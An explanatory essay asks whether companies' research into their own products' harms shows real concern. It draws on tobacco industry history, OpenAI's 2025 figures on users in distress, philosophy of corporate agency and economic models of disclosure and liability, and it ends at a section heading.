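# Does a company's research on the harms of its own products show that it cares about them?

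## What company research on its own products' harms is, and why its meaning is disputed

Many companies do self-monitoring research, meaning research that a company runs, commissions or controls on harm its own products may cause. For example, a cigarette maker pays for research on lung cancer, a chemical manufacturer tests a compound on animals, a social media firm surveys teenagers about their mood, and an AI company counts the conversations in which a user seems to be in danger.

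Some people take this research as proof that a company cares about the people who use its products. Others think it mainly helps the company head off criticism, regulation and lawsuits. The answer affects how far governments and customers should trust a company to monitor itself.

### Who runs the research and who can stop it

Self-monitoring research takes several forms, which differ mostly in who can block a result's publication. In an in-house study, the company's employees choose the question, gather the data and write the report, and managers decide whether anyone outside reads it. In a commissioned study, a laboratory, consultancy or academic does the work for a fee, and the contract determines who owns the results. An industry research body pools money from competing firms, often under a board of scientists, which partly separates any one firm from the findings. In joint work with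 a university, the company usually provides data or money in exchange for the academics' methods and reputation, and much depends on whether the academics may publish without the company's consent.

Control over release matters because it lets a company publish favourable results and withhold unfavourable ones, which is called selective disclosure. The definition excludes government-funded studies by scientists with no tie to the company, even if the company later quotes them.

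### Cigarettes in 1954 and a chatbot in 2025

On January 4, 1954, a group of American tobacco companies and trade associations ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. Experiments on mice had just given wide publicity to the theory that smoking causes lung cancer. In the advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), the sponsors called this suspicion "a matter of deep concern to us" and promised money for research on tobacco and health. The committee, a new body, would direct the research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity", with a board of outside advisers. Before any of this research was done, the sponsors also declared their belief that their products were "not injurious to health".

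In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, estimated how many of its users show signs of acute distress. It estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported that it had updated the model with help from more than 170 clinicians, and that replies that fell short of its own standard had become 65% to 80% less common. "This work is deeply important to us," the company wrote.

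The tobacco companies' and OpenAI's declarations of feeling are nearly interchangeable, so they can hardly settle anything. Their conduct differs, though. The tobacco companies promised research while denying that anyone had proved harm, whereas OpenAI published awkward figures and described a change to its product. A sceptic could still object that OpenAI wrote the standard, measured itself against it and chose when to publish. The headline of City AM's *ChatGPT*, an article on the same announcement, called the upgrade "an illusion of care".

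### Four motives, often in one building

The charitable explanation is that the company looks for harm because it wants to reduce it, even at some cost. A less flattering explanation is pre-emption, or acting voluntarily to forestall criticism, regulation or lawsuits. A company that already has a research programme can point to it when a legislator proposes to impose one. The 1954 advertisement fits this motive easily, since TIRC's sponsors presented the committee as their answer to people who had asked what they were doing about "the public's concern".

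A company may also do this research to prepare for lawsuits that it expects no matter what it does. It wants to know what the other side's experts will find and to be able to show a court that it took care. But in American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant internal documents during a stage called discovery, so a damaging study can become the plaintiff's best evidence. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential legal advice out of court, except advice that furthers a crime or fraud, which gives the company a reason to run sensitive research through its lawyers.

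A company may also research its product's harms to improve the product, a motive that needs no moral explanation. OpenAI describes a loop, much like a manufacturer's quality control, of defining a problem, measuring it, checking the approach with outside experts, mitigating the risk and measuring again.

A company can have more than one of these motives. A safety researcher, a product manager and a lawyer might all approve the same study counting suicidal users, the researcher to keep some of them alive, the manager to fix a model that upsets customers, and the lawyer to have a record of reasonable care. In *Corporate Moral Credit*, Rozeboom discusses a similar mix of motives at the software company Salesforce. After publicised police violence against Black people, Salesforce promised to double its number of Black employees in leadership positions and to spend $100 million on Black-owned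 businesses and suppliers. Rozeboom thinks it is fair to raise the suspicion that Salesforce only wanted to avoid the damage of looking complacent, but holds that a company can deserve moral credit while also caring about its profits.

AI companies are accused of publicizing their products' dangers as marketing, a charge cigarette makers never faced. At a Council on Foreign Relations *CEO Speaker Series* event, the interviewer told Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a cynic would call its talk of mission "all marketing". CBS News reports that some in Silicon Valley say Amodei overhypes the risks of AI to boost Anthropic's reputation and business. Amodei replied that some of the claims "can be verified now". The accusation makes some sense for warnings about very capable future systems, because a dangerous system is also an impressive one, but much less for a count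 of users in psychosis, which doesn't make the product more appealing.

Motives can also differ between levels of a company. Executives may approve a study for public relations, and the researchers may then carry it out sincerely. Or the researchers may find something alarming that never reaches the executives. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, describe how that happens. Subordinates draft the proposals on which a board votes, and the board never sees the options they dropped. A board full of environmentalists can therefore vote for a plan that damages the environment, unaware that a cleaner one existed. So a researcher's sincerity is much weaker evidence about the firm than about the researcher.

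### What it could mean for a company to care

"The company cares" may just be shorthand for "most people in the company care". The philosopher Anthony Quinton took this view of groups in general, and called talk of group beliefs and emotions "plainly metaphorical" (quoted in List 2019, *Group Responsibility*). If he was right, we find out whether a company cares by finding out whether most of its staff do.

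Peter French, whose work opened much of the modern debate, thought that whether blame for a group's actions divides among its members depends on the kind of group. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, he distinguished aggregates, such as the crowd that forms around a car accident, from conglomerates, such as corporations, which have procedures for making decisions and keep their identity as members come and go. He held that blame for what an aggregate does divides among the people in it, while blame for what a conglomerate does belongs to the conglomerate as a whole.

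List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, defend the stronger claim that group agents really exist, over and above their members. List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode goals, and a capacity to act on the two together. Even a thermostat meets this definition, though only just. List then argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms do without ascribing aims to them, and that when a science must ascribe a property to something, we have reason, though not conclusive reason, to think the thing has it.

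The best-known illustration is a court of three judges. A defendant is liable only if the act took place, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so every judge thinks the defendant is not liable. But a majority accepts each condition, so a court that decides each condition by majority must find the defendant liable. A product-safety committee could arrive in the same way at a recall that none of its members wants.

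Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, replies that this leaves out how members act strategically when they can foresee the result. By doing so, they control which attitudes the group forms and are responsible for its behaviour. In the court example, the first judge, who privately thinks that the act took place, could flip the verdict by voting that it did not. Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that individual members are always causally responsible for what a corporation does and that we only ever speak "as if" the corporation had intentions.

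Even if firms have goals, caring seems to require more. Björnsson and Hess think that a firm can have a working equivalent of guilt. In their example, a competitor publicly accuses an invented chemical company, Acme, of polluting a river with its new production line. Acme investigates, and its board votes that the company is responsible. It reprimands the managers, gives to environmental causes and starts an expensive clean-up. All this can happen while every individual in the firm privately believes the charge is false. Björnsson and Hess count this as guilt because recognising responsibility triggers the response directly, through policies, training and culture, without anyone first working out that an apology would benefit the company. Such guilt may well be possible. But Acme investigates only after a public outcry and publicises its donations, and a company interested only in pre-emption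 would do the same, so an outsider could not tell from this episode which kind of company Acme is.

Rozeboom's account is more useful on that point because it breaks care into parts. On this account, caring for someone means understanding what one's actions are like for them, keeping track of whatever threatens their well-being, and therefore wanting to remove the threat. Rozeboom argues that a company's decision procedures could do all of this without any feelings, and leaves open how many real companies do. Research on its own products' harms plainly helps a company keep track of threats, and perhaps gives it some of the understanding, but does not provide the desire to remove them.

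Sepinwall objects that a corporation, even if it is a moral agent, is not a fit target for blame, because only a being with feelings can experience guilt. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Unemotional Corporation* makes the same argument, saying that corporations cannot appreciate how it feels to be the victim of a wrong.

Whether research reveals concern does not, I think it is fair to say, depend on who wins this dispute.

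Even if Velasquez is right, we can ask whether a company behaves, year after year, as if its customers' safety mattered to it, and the answer helps predict what it will do with the next bad finding. Sepinwall's argument is about who deserves blame, and a company without feelings can still reliably give up money to keep its customers safe.

Concern, then, means a firm's settled readiness to give up profit to reduce harm, shown in what it does with its findings. A single concession under pressure doesn't qualify, and neither does product improvement, where safety pays for itself. Pre-emption is harder to distinguish from concern because it also costs money now, but a pre-empting firm expects to recover the money through lighter regulation or fewer lawsuits, and its spending should shrink when the threat does. Concern also comes in degrees. Björnsson and Hess themselves expect Acme to weaken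 its environmental commitment if the clean version of a product turns out "wildly expensive".

The definition is close to the test in *Corporate Sincerity* (Rozeboom, 2025), which counts a company as sincere when the values it expresses actually guide what it says and does. People already argue about companies' sincerity in this way. When the American retailer Hobby Lobby sought a religious exemption from paying for certain contraceptives, its supporters pointed out that it closed its stores on Sundays, and its critics pointed out that it had smuggled artifacts from Iraq.

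### How much a piece of evidence should move anyone

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it would be likelier if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second, and it converts old odds into new ones:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the firm is concerned ÷ probability of the evidence if it is unconcerned)

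The percentages below are invented, and the last column starts from even odds that a firm is concerned.

| What an observer learns about the firm | Concerned firms | Unconcerned firms | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs research on its products' harms | 90% | 70% | about 1.3 to 1 for concern |
| It runs no such research | 10% | 30% | 3 to 1 against |
| It publishes a damaging result and changes the product before outside pressure | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 for concern |
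| It does not do so | 40% | 90% | 2.25 to 1 against |

On these numbers, the mere existence of research raises the probability that a firm is concerned only from 50% to about 56%, because most unconcerned firms have other reasons to do research. Publishing a damaging result and acting on it early raises the probability to about 86%. The absence of research is stronger evidence of unconcern than its presence is of concern. Multiplying 1.3 by 6 would count the research twice, because a firm that publishes a damaging result of its own must already have done the research, and the 6 to 1 ratio accounts for that.

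The starting point also matters. Someone who begins with odds of 1 to 4 that the company cares, a probability of 20%, reaches only 24% after learning that the research exists, and 60% after learning of the early publication and change.

The condition about outside pressure matters a lot, because once a scandal breaks, unconcerned firms also have good reason to publish and to change their products. If half of them would do so, against 80% of concerned firms (again invented numbers), the ratio falls from 6 to 1.6. OpenAI's 2025 figures raise this difficulty, because the Australian Psychological Society reported them alongside a family's allegation that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to take his own life.

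## Economic models of why firms investigate and disclose harm

A firm that cares only about profit may still have good reasons to test its products for harm and publish some of what it finds. Since the early 1980s, economists have worked out when this is true, using models in which firms only maximise profit.

### Why buyers should treat silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may print it on the label, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to the label. A seller with three apples would earn more by writing "at least three" than by leaving the box unlabelled, so buyers should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Likewise, they should read "at least six" as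 exactly six.

The same reasoning, which economists call unravelling, applies to harm. Suppose four firms sell products that do harm worth 0, 20, 40 and 60 to the average buyer. The harmless firm publishes at once. Buyers then expect harm of 40 on average from the three silent firms, so the firm at 20 does better by publishing, and after that so does the firm at 40. Only the worst firm stays silent, and buyers can infer that its product does harm worth 60.

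Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesperson who chooses which facts to show a customer. The customer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any fact the salesperson withholds is very unfavourable. Milgrom also considered a customer who can take in only a few of many facts. The salesperson then reports the most favourable ones, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. This version better fits a company that has thirty studies on file and publicises three.

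If unravelling worked perfectly, publishing a mediocre result would show nothing about a firm's character, since every firm except the worst would have to do it. Governments would not need to require disclosure either. Grossman drew that conclusion but told readers to view it "with extreme caution", because the argument fails when disclosure is costly. The argument also assumes that the seller knows the product's quality and that buyers know the seller knows.

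### Why silence pays when nobody knows who has looked

Unravelling often fails in real markets, and why it fails is one of the main theoretical questions in Dranove and Jin's (2010) survey, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave one of the standard answers. If outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has any information, a firm with bad news can pass for one with no news. Dye was writing about managers and shareholders, but the idea also applies to what firms know about their products.

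Suppose buyers value a product at 100 minus the harm they expect from it, and the actual harm is either 60 or 0, with equal chance. Half of all firms have tested their products and know which. These firms can publish the result or stay silent.

A firm that tests and finds no harm publishes the result and sells at 100, while one that finds harm stays silent. Out of every four firms, one publishes and three are silent. Two of the silent firms never tested and have an expected harm of 30 each, and the third is hiding harm of 60. The average harm among the three is 40, so buyers pay a silent firm 60. A firm that tests has an even chance of selling at 100 or 60, for an expected price of 80, while a firm that doesn't test gets 60. Testing therefore gains 20 a unit, which gives a firm a reason to test even if nobody in it cares about customers.

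The example rests on strong assumptions. Testing costs nothing, and published results are true and easy to check. Buyers are all alike, know the odds, and draw the right conclusion when a firm publishes nothing. Firms can charge whatever buyers will pay, cannot make the product safer, and have no reputation to protect. They are also not liable for the harm they cause.

The size of the gain depends on how many other firms have tested.

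| Share of firms that have tested | Price a silent firm gets | What a tested firm expects | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Half | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Nine in ten | about 45 | about 73 | about 27 |
| All | 40 | 70 | 30 |

In the bottom row, buyers know that every firm has tested, so they infer from a firm's silence that it found harm, as Grossman argued. In the rows above, testing becomes more attractive as more firms do it, because buyers think worse of a silent firm. If a test cost 18 a unit, an industry could settle with no firms testing or with all of them testing, since no firm would want to be the first to test or the only one that hadn't. So when safety research spreads across an industry, it may show only that each company is afraid of looking as if it has something to hide.

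Firms as a group gain nothing from this, since average takings are 70 in every row and the tested firms gain only what the untested ones lose. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe firms with bad results as riding "on the coattails" of firms that have no results. An untested firm would like to prove its ignorance, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can't, since no auditor could certify that a company does not know something. Buyers' suspicion is therefore partly unfair, because, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out, a seller who stays silent may have no information to disclose.

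Outsiders can weaken the coattails effect by finding out who has tested. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, shows that a firm withholds less as investors become more likely to know that it has information. In the worked example, suppose a hidden bad result has an even chance of leaking. A firm whose result leaks sells at 40. Buyers pay 64 instead of 60 for the firms that remain silent, because leaks have exposed some of the firms that were hiding bad results. The gain from testing therefore falls from 20 to 12.

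That rise from 60 to 64 rewards firms that keep their secrets. Schaefer (2022) finds the same two-sided effect in a model of company managers. When leaks are more likely, information is harder to hide, but a firm that hides it successfully has a higher market price, so managers have more reason to try. After a leak, such as that of Meta's research on teenagers, a company could reasonably publish more or study less.

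### What changes when firms must publish

Now suppose the law requires every firm that tests its product to publish the results, and everyone knows which firms have not tested. A firm that tests sells at 100 or 40, for an expected price of 70, which is the same price an untested firm gets. Testing doesn't raise the expected price, so if it costs anything, a firm interested only in profit won't test and will have no results to publish.

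Whether this is bad for the public depends on what the information can be used for. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise the value of a thing from mere foreknowledge, which cannot. The worked example involves only foreknowledge. Even a harmful product is worth 40 to buyers, so they all buy whatever a test finds, and the test changes how much each of them pays without preventing any harm. Shavell concludes that sellers investigate too much when disclosure is voluntary and that mandatory disclosure is the better rule. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* later showed that this conclusion depends on sellers and buyers starting out equally informed. If sellers already know more than buyers before they investigate, as they often do, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome.

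In Polinsky and Shavell's model, information is useful because buyers value the product differently. In their numerical examples, nine in ten buyers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. Harm is either 4 or 6, production is free, and testing costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half. Welfare is the value buyers get from the product minus harm and the cost of testing.

| | Harm is 4 with 80% chance | Harm is 4 with 25% chance |
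|---|---|---|
| Gain from testing if firms must publish | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Gain from testing if firms may stay silent | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Welfare if firms must publish | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Welfare if firms may stay silent | 0.70 | 0.163 |

When a product is probably fairly safe, firms with cheap tests run them whether or not they must publish the results. Allowing silence then only misleads people, so a duty to publish is better. When the product is probably dangerous, most buyers stay away unless a firm can show them a good result. Under a duty to publish, a test gains a firm 0.175 and costs at least 0.2, so no firm tests and those buyers stay away. If firms may stay silent, those with cheap tests run them and publish the results if they are good.

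Unlike in the simpler example, a firm that must publish its results still gains a little from testing, because knowing its risk lets it set a better price. But this gain is usually smaller than the information's value to society. With linear demand, Polinsky and Shavell calculate that it is exactly half. They see the right to hide bad results as a crude way of making up the difference. In the table, allowing silence does only slightly better than requiring publication, and they could not find a simple rule for when to expect that result.

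A government that could also order the right tests would not face this trade-off, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to choose them. They cite American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke.

What we can infer about a company's motives from its research depends on whether it must disclose the results. If managers may hide them, even a company that cares only about profit has good reason to do the research, so we learn little about its motives from the fact that it does. Voluntary research is harder to explain by profit alone when the company must publish whatever it finds.

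### How liability can reward ignorance

Polinsky and Shavell then add liability, and find that its effect depends on its form. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care. Firms therefore take due care and never pay, so the results above still hold. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, even if the firm was careful. Buyers who expect full compensation don't mind the risk, so it makes no difference whether firms must publish.

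In the worked example, strict liability means that every firm sells at 100 and then pays out 60 if its product is harmful or 0 if it is safe. Tested and untested firms both expect to net 70, so testing is useful only if the firm can act on the result. If a repair that costs 20 would remove the harm, a tested firm expects to net 90. The firm again gains 20 from testing, but now by making the product safer rather than by hiding the danger.

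All this assumes that courts can tell who caused the harm. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that with toxic chemicals they usually can't, because a cancer may appear decades after exposure and have many possible causes. American courts still expect the victim to produce research linking the product to the illness, even though the manufacturer is best placed to do it. A manufacturer can generally avoid liability by doing no research, and any research it does may produce the evidence that ruins it. Even exemplary testing doesn't reliably protect a firm in court. Wagner concludes that it is "only rational" for manufacturers to choose ignorance.

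A few more invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose injured buyers win 5% of the time if no study exists, 30% of the time if the firm's own files contain one, and never if the firm warned them. Suppose also that buyers ignore possible damages when they decide what to pay. A firm that has not tested its product then expects to pay 1.5 per unit in damages, and a firm that has tested expects to pay 9, so the gain from testing falls from 20 to 12.5.

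If the 30% rises to 60%, perhaps because legal discovery has become more thorough, a firm that finds harm does better to publish it than to hide it. Only untested firms then stay silent, so buyers no longer suspect silent firms of hiding harm, and those firms' products sell at 70. Testing now gains a firm just 1.5, so although lawsuits make firms disclose the harm they find, firms have almost no reason to look for it.

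As evidence, Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for over 80% of the chemicals then in commerce. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) found that the most basic safety information was missing for most of the important chemicals on the American market. These figures are nearly thirty years old, and other factors, such as the cost of testing, could also explain them. Wagner attributes the lack of research only partly to the liability rules.

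Some ignorance is also unavoidable. Wagner distinguishes uncertainty that a reasonable investment in research would remove from uncertainty that science cannot resolve. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would have to dose three million animals and keep another three million for comparison. It would be unfair to blame a company for not running a study that large, but a routine animal test is feasible, so the lack of one can count against it.

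The main counterforce is liability for what a firm should have known, which can restore the incentive to test without restoring the incentive to hide harm. A court can ask what a careful manufacturer would have discovered, and treat a firm that never tested as if it had discovered the same thing. If injured buyers in the example win 60% of the time whether or not a study exists, a firm that hasn't tested now expects to pay 18 in damages, testing gains 18, and a firm that finds harm still does better to publish.

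Even if a court is willing to assume that the firm knew of a danger, the victim still has to prove that the danger was real and caused this particular illness, and the study that would have shown it doesn't exist. Proof is easier for harms that appear immediately after exposure, or for rare diseases that point to a single cause. For other harms, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes liability rules that would make corporations investigate dangers they have deliberately avoided studying, as well as disclose what they know.

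Regulation, like lawsuits, can discourage firms from studying the harm they cause. Wagner (2004) argues that existing laws do not require firms to assess the harm they may be doing, and penalise those that do with additional regulation. When the stakes are high, firms also spend money on discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful. A company can therefore have a large research budget and still avoid investigating whether its products cause harm.

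### How voluntary action can keep stricter rules away

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model how firms can pre-empt a law by cleaning up voluntarily. Consumers must spend time and money to lobby for a law. If firms have already cleaned up enough, the law would achieve too little to be worth lobbying for.

Suppose a strict law would reduce harm to the public by 50, and a campaign for it would cost the public 20. The public would gain a net 30, so it campaigns. If the industry first voluntarily reduces harm by 30, a law would add only another 20. That equals the cost of the campaign, so the public doesn't campaign. The public is as well off as it would have been with the law, after the cost of campaigning, and the industry avoids the remaining 20 of reductions. If the law would also have been clumsy or expensive to administer, everyone may be better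 off. This kind of pre-emption reduces harm even though the industry acts out of self-interest.

The public does worse when the campaign's organisers bear only part of the harm. If they bear half, they would gain 25 from the law and pay 20 for the campaign, so they would go ahead. But a voluntary reduction of only 10 is enough to stop them, because the law would then bring them a further gain of just 20, which is what the campaign costs. The public as a whole gets 10 instead of 30.

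The public does worse still when the voluntary action only looks like a reduction. Research can easily give that impression, because a study reduces no harm until someone acts on it. If people mistake a promise of research for a reduction of 30, they will not campaign and will get no reduction at all. The American tobacco companies' 1954 newspaper advertisement fits this case, because it promised studies but did not change any cigarettes.

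Maxwell and colleagues also report that American firms cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew. They measured that threat by membership in conservation groups. The finding supports the model, but companies might have been responding to their customers and employees, who probably also want cleaner firms in places where many people join such groups.

Voluntary programmes can also appear when there is no threat. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) covers programmes in which a government offers firms publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. Lyon argues that these may be weak tools that governments turn to when political opposition has blocked a tax, whereas earlier models treated them as a cheap and superior way to avoid inefficient regulation. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* gives several explanations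 for the surge of corporate environmental activity, including that cutting pollution cuts costs. So a voluntary commitment alone doesn't show whether the firm feared a law, knew that none was coming, or wanted to save money.

### Which acts an unconcerned firm would not copy

An act is a costly signal if a firm without the relevant trait would find it too expensive to copy. Milgrom mentions the best-known example, Spence's theory that workers use higher education to signal their talent to employers. The signal works only if studying is harder for less talented workers, since otherwise they would enrol too.

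The worked example, with half of firms tested and no liability, puts a price on the acts that people cite as proof of concern.

| Act | Effect on the profit of an unconcerned firm, per unit |
|---|---|
| Testing, with freedom to hide the result | Gains 20 |
| Publishing a finding of no harm | Gains 40 |
| Promising to compensate buyers for any harm, when the product is harmless | Gains 40 |
| Promising to compensate buyers for any harm, when the product does harm of 60 | Loses 20 |
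| Making a binding promise, before testing, to publish whatever it finds | Loses 10, compared with testing and keeping the choice |
| Publishing a finding of harm that nobody would otherwise have discovered | Loses 20 |
| Paying 50 to remove a harm it could have hidden, then publishing | Loses 10 |

Grossman showed that a warranty, which is a promise of compensation, can reveal a great deal about a product whose quality buyers cannot check directly, because it costs a firm nothing if the product is safe and a lot if it is harmful. A warranty therefore indicates that the product is safe, or at least that the firm believes so. A company that is indifferent to its customers will still gladly offer one if its product happens to be harmless. Most of the signals in this literature likewise reveal whether a product is safe, so they are of limited use for judging whether a company cares.

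The last three acts in the table come closer to showing that a firm cares. An unconcerned firm in the model would never choose them, so a firm that does must want something besides profit. The repair also allows a rough estimate of how much the firm values avoiding harm. The firm gives up 10 to spare a buyer harm of 60, so it must value each dollar of harm avoided at at least about 17 cents. If the repair cost 60 instead, the firm would give up 20, and this minimum would rise to about 33 cents.

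This result doesn't hold when reputation matters. Grossman deliberately assumed that seller and buyer would never meet again, but real companies sell to the same people for decades. If publishing a bad result earns a company trust worth 25 a unit in later sales, an unconcerned company will pay the 20 and publish. The more firmly observers treat an act as proof of concern, the more an unconcerned company gains by doing it. The act is a reliable signal only while a company loses more by it than it gains from the admiration. OpenAI's publication of its estimates of users in distress would be a reliable signal only if outsiders were unlikely to learn the figures some other way, and if the credit OpenAI expected was worth less than the embarrassment.

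Buyers may also be less alert than the models require. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* models a market in which a small fraction of buyers always assume that the product is very safe. These buyers raise the profits of both safer and less safe firms and weaken the incentive to disclose. In such a market, even a safe firm may not publish, so its silence is not a sign that it is indifferent to harm.

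None of these models can identify an actual company's motive. They prove that the profit motive is enough to produce a great deal of research and some disclosure, but not that it did so in a given case. A firm that was concerned about harm would also test its products and publish its good results. To apply the table to a real company, an observer would need to know how likely the company thought a leak was at the time, what it expected a lawsuit to cost, whether it expected a new law, and how it thought the repair would affect profits. Companies do write down such estimates, though they seldom publish them.

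## What tobacco companies' internal documents show about their research

The cigarette companies wrote down what they knew about smoking and what they hoped to gain from research, and anyone can now read much of it. Historians probably have no comparable record for any other industry.

### How the files became public

The first large batch of documents leaked in 1994, when somebody sent about 4,000 pages from Brown and Williamson, one of the biggest American cigarette makers, to Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had secretly copied thousands of its documents. Glantz and four colleagues described the leaked pages in papers in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in July 1995. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, this was the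 first research on the industry's internal documents, and it helped turn public health officials away from treating the companies as partners.

Lawsuits made far more documents public. American states sued the companies in the 1990s to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies settled with four states separately in 1997 and 1998, and with the other 46 jointly in 1998. The settlements opened the litigation files to the public. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* puts the total at over 47 million pages. In 2006 a federal judge ordered the companies to keep publishing for 15 years the documents they produced in American health lawsuits, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*.

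One important collection became public through a donation rather than through leaks or lawsuits. John Hill, whose firm Hill and Knowlton ran the industry's public relations, gave his papers to the Wisconsin Historical Society in 1964, and the client files opened to researchers after 1989. The historian Allan Brandt quotes them at length in his expert testimony, the Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*. The government hired Brandt to help win its case, so the testimony is one side's account.

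A company's private files are much better evidence of its motives than its published studies. A published study shows what the company asked and what it was willing to print. The files may also contain the results it withheld, the date an executive read them, and the reasons people gave each other for doing the research. But executives who expect lawsuits write carefully, so a memo may not reveal what its author thought.

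### A publicity campaign becomes a research programme

On December 14, 1953, the heads of all the large American cigarette companies except Liggett, which declined, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to Brandt, they had avoided such meetings since 1939, after a conviction for price fixing. New studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and the fall in sales and share prices that came with them, now worried the executives more than antitrust law did.

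The tobacco companies first wanted a "Tobacco Industry Committee for Public Information". Hill, their public relations adviser, doubted that a campaign calling the harm "unproven" would work, because it might look self-interested, and suggested that the industry sponsor new research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* similarly reports that Hill convinced the chief executives that it was better to support science than to shun it. So the research programme began as Hill's proposal for improving a publicity campaign. In an early assessment of the task, Hill and Knowlton wrote, "There is only one problem – confidence, and how to establish it".

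The day after the meeting, Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown and Williamson, wrote that cancer research could be "only half an answer". The other half was public relations, which he called "basically a selling tool". He wrote that one of the hardest problems would be "how to handle significantly negative research results, if, as, and when they develop". A few months later, he became the first chairman of the new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

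Any sensible company plans for bad results, and the "if" in that last remark suggests that Hartnett did not regard them as certain. But a company that put its customers' health first would also have discussed what to do about the cigarettes. In the passages that Brandt quotes, Hartnett and the advisers discuss only what to tell people.

The companies also agreed from the beginning that none of them would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than others, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009). None would advertise that a filter or a longer butt made its brand less likely to cause "you-know-what". Such a pact prevents the unravelling Grossman describes, so buyers can learn nothing from any one company's silence. The pact did not hold completely, since the companies later sold low-tar brands as "health reassurance".

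Hill and Knowlton's executives wrote the Frank Statement, the tobacco companies' newspaper advertisement of January 1954. In it, the companies promised research and said they accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". In March 1954 George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, told tobacco distributors that if the company had any knowledge that it was selling a harmful product, "we would stop business tomorrow".

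### What the research committee paid for

Before the Plaza meeting, many researchers had urged the companies to fund the National Research Council, the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute, because the public would believe only an independent assessment. The companies set up their own organization instead. This is probably the most telling decision of the period, because the same money would have bought at least as much science from an outside institute, and the main thing the companies would have lost is control over the questions and the answers.

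The tobacco companies kept a good deal of control over the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Its executive director, W. T. Hoyt, came from the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and had no scientific background. Hill and Knowlton executives and industry scientists chose the scientific director, and a committee of industry lawyers oversaw all of its work with liability in mind. In 1964 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee became the Council for Tobacco Research.

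Most of its scientific programme dealt with the basic mechanisms of cancer. Brandt called this work distant from, if not completely irrelevant to, the risks of smoking. That may be too harsh, because knowing how tumours form could eventually help explain how smoke causes them. But the work was little use to a smoker deciding whether to quit. It also suited the companies' public position, held for more than forty years, that the harms of smoking were an open question and needed more research.

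At least one senior insider, Brown and Williamson's general counsel Addison Yeaman, saw the arrangement in much the same way. He wrote in 1963 that the committee was "conceived as a public relations gesture" and had functioned as one, "however undefiled" its scientific board and grants might be. Yeaman was arguing for a better research body, so the memo also shows that not everyone in the industry was satisfied with using research for public relations.

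Ordinary grants went through the board of scientific advisers, but a second stream of money, called special projects, did not. In its proposed findings for the federal case, the Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended these projects, the companies approved them, and lawyers then administered the work. Kessler (2006), the judge in that case, described the special projects in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* as joint research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers, and discussed them alongside "witness development" and special accounts that lawyers ran. According to the D.C. Circuit, the trial evidence showed that the projects were meant to produce favourable results and to supply witnesses for court.

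Choosing projects this way has much the same effect as selective disclosure but is harder for outsiders to detect. Suppose a lawyer funds ten studies of whether air pollution, diet or heredity causes lung cancer, and none of whether smoking does. Even if the scientists do all ten honestly and publish every result, readers will still see a long list of possible causes other than smoking. A search for unpublished data would find nothing wrong.

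In the 1970s, the companies began using the same approach for second-hand smoke, which the European Environment Agency describes as history repeating itself. Few facts supported their position, and they worried that their own studies would produce unfavorable results, so they created the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund studies that would appear independent.

### What the companies' own scientists found

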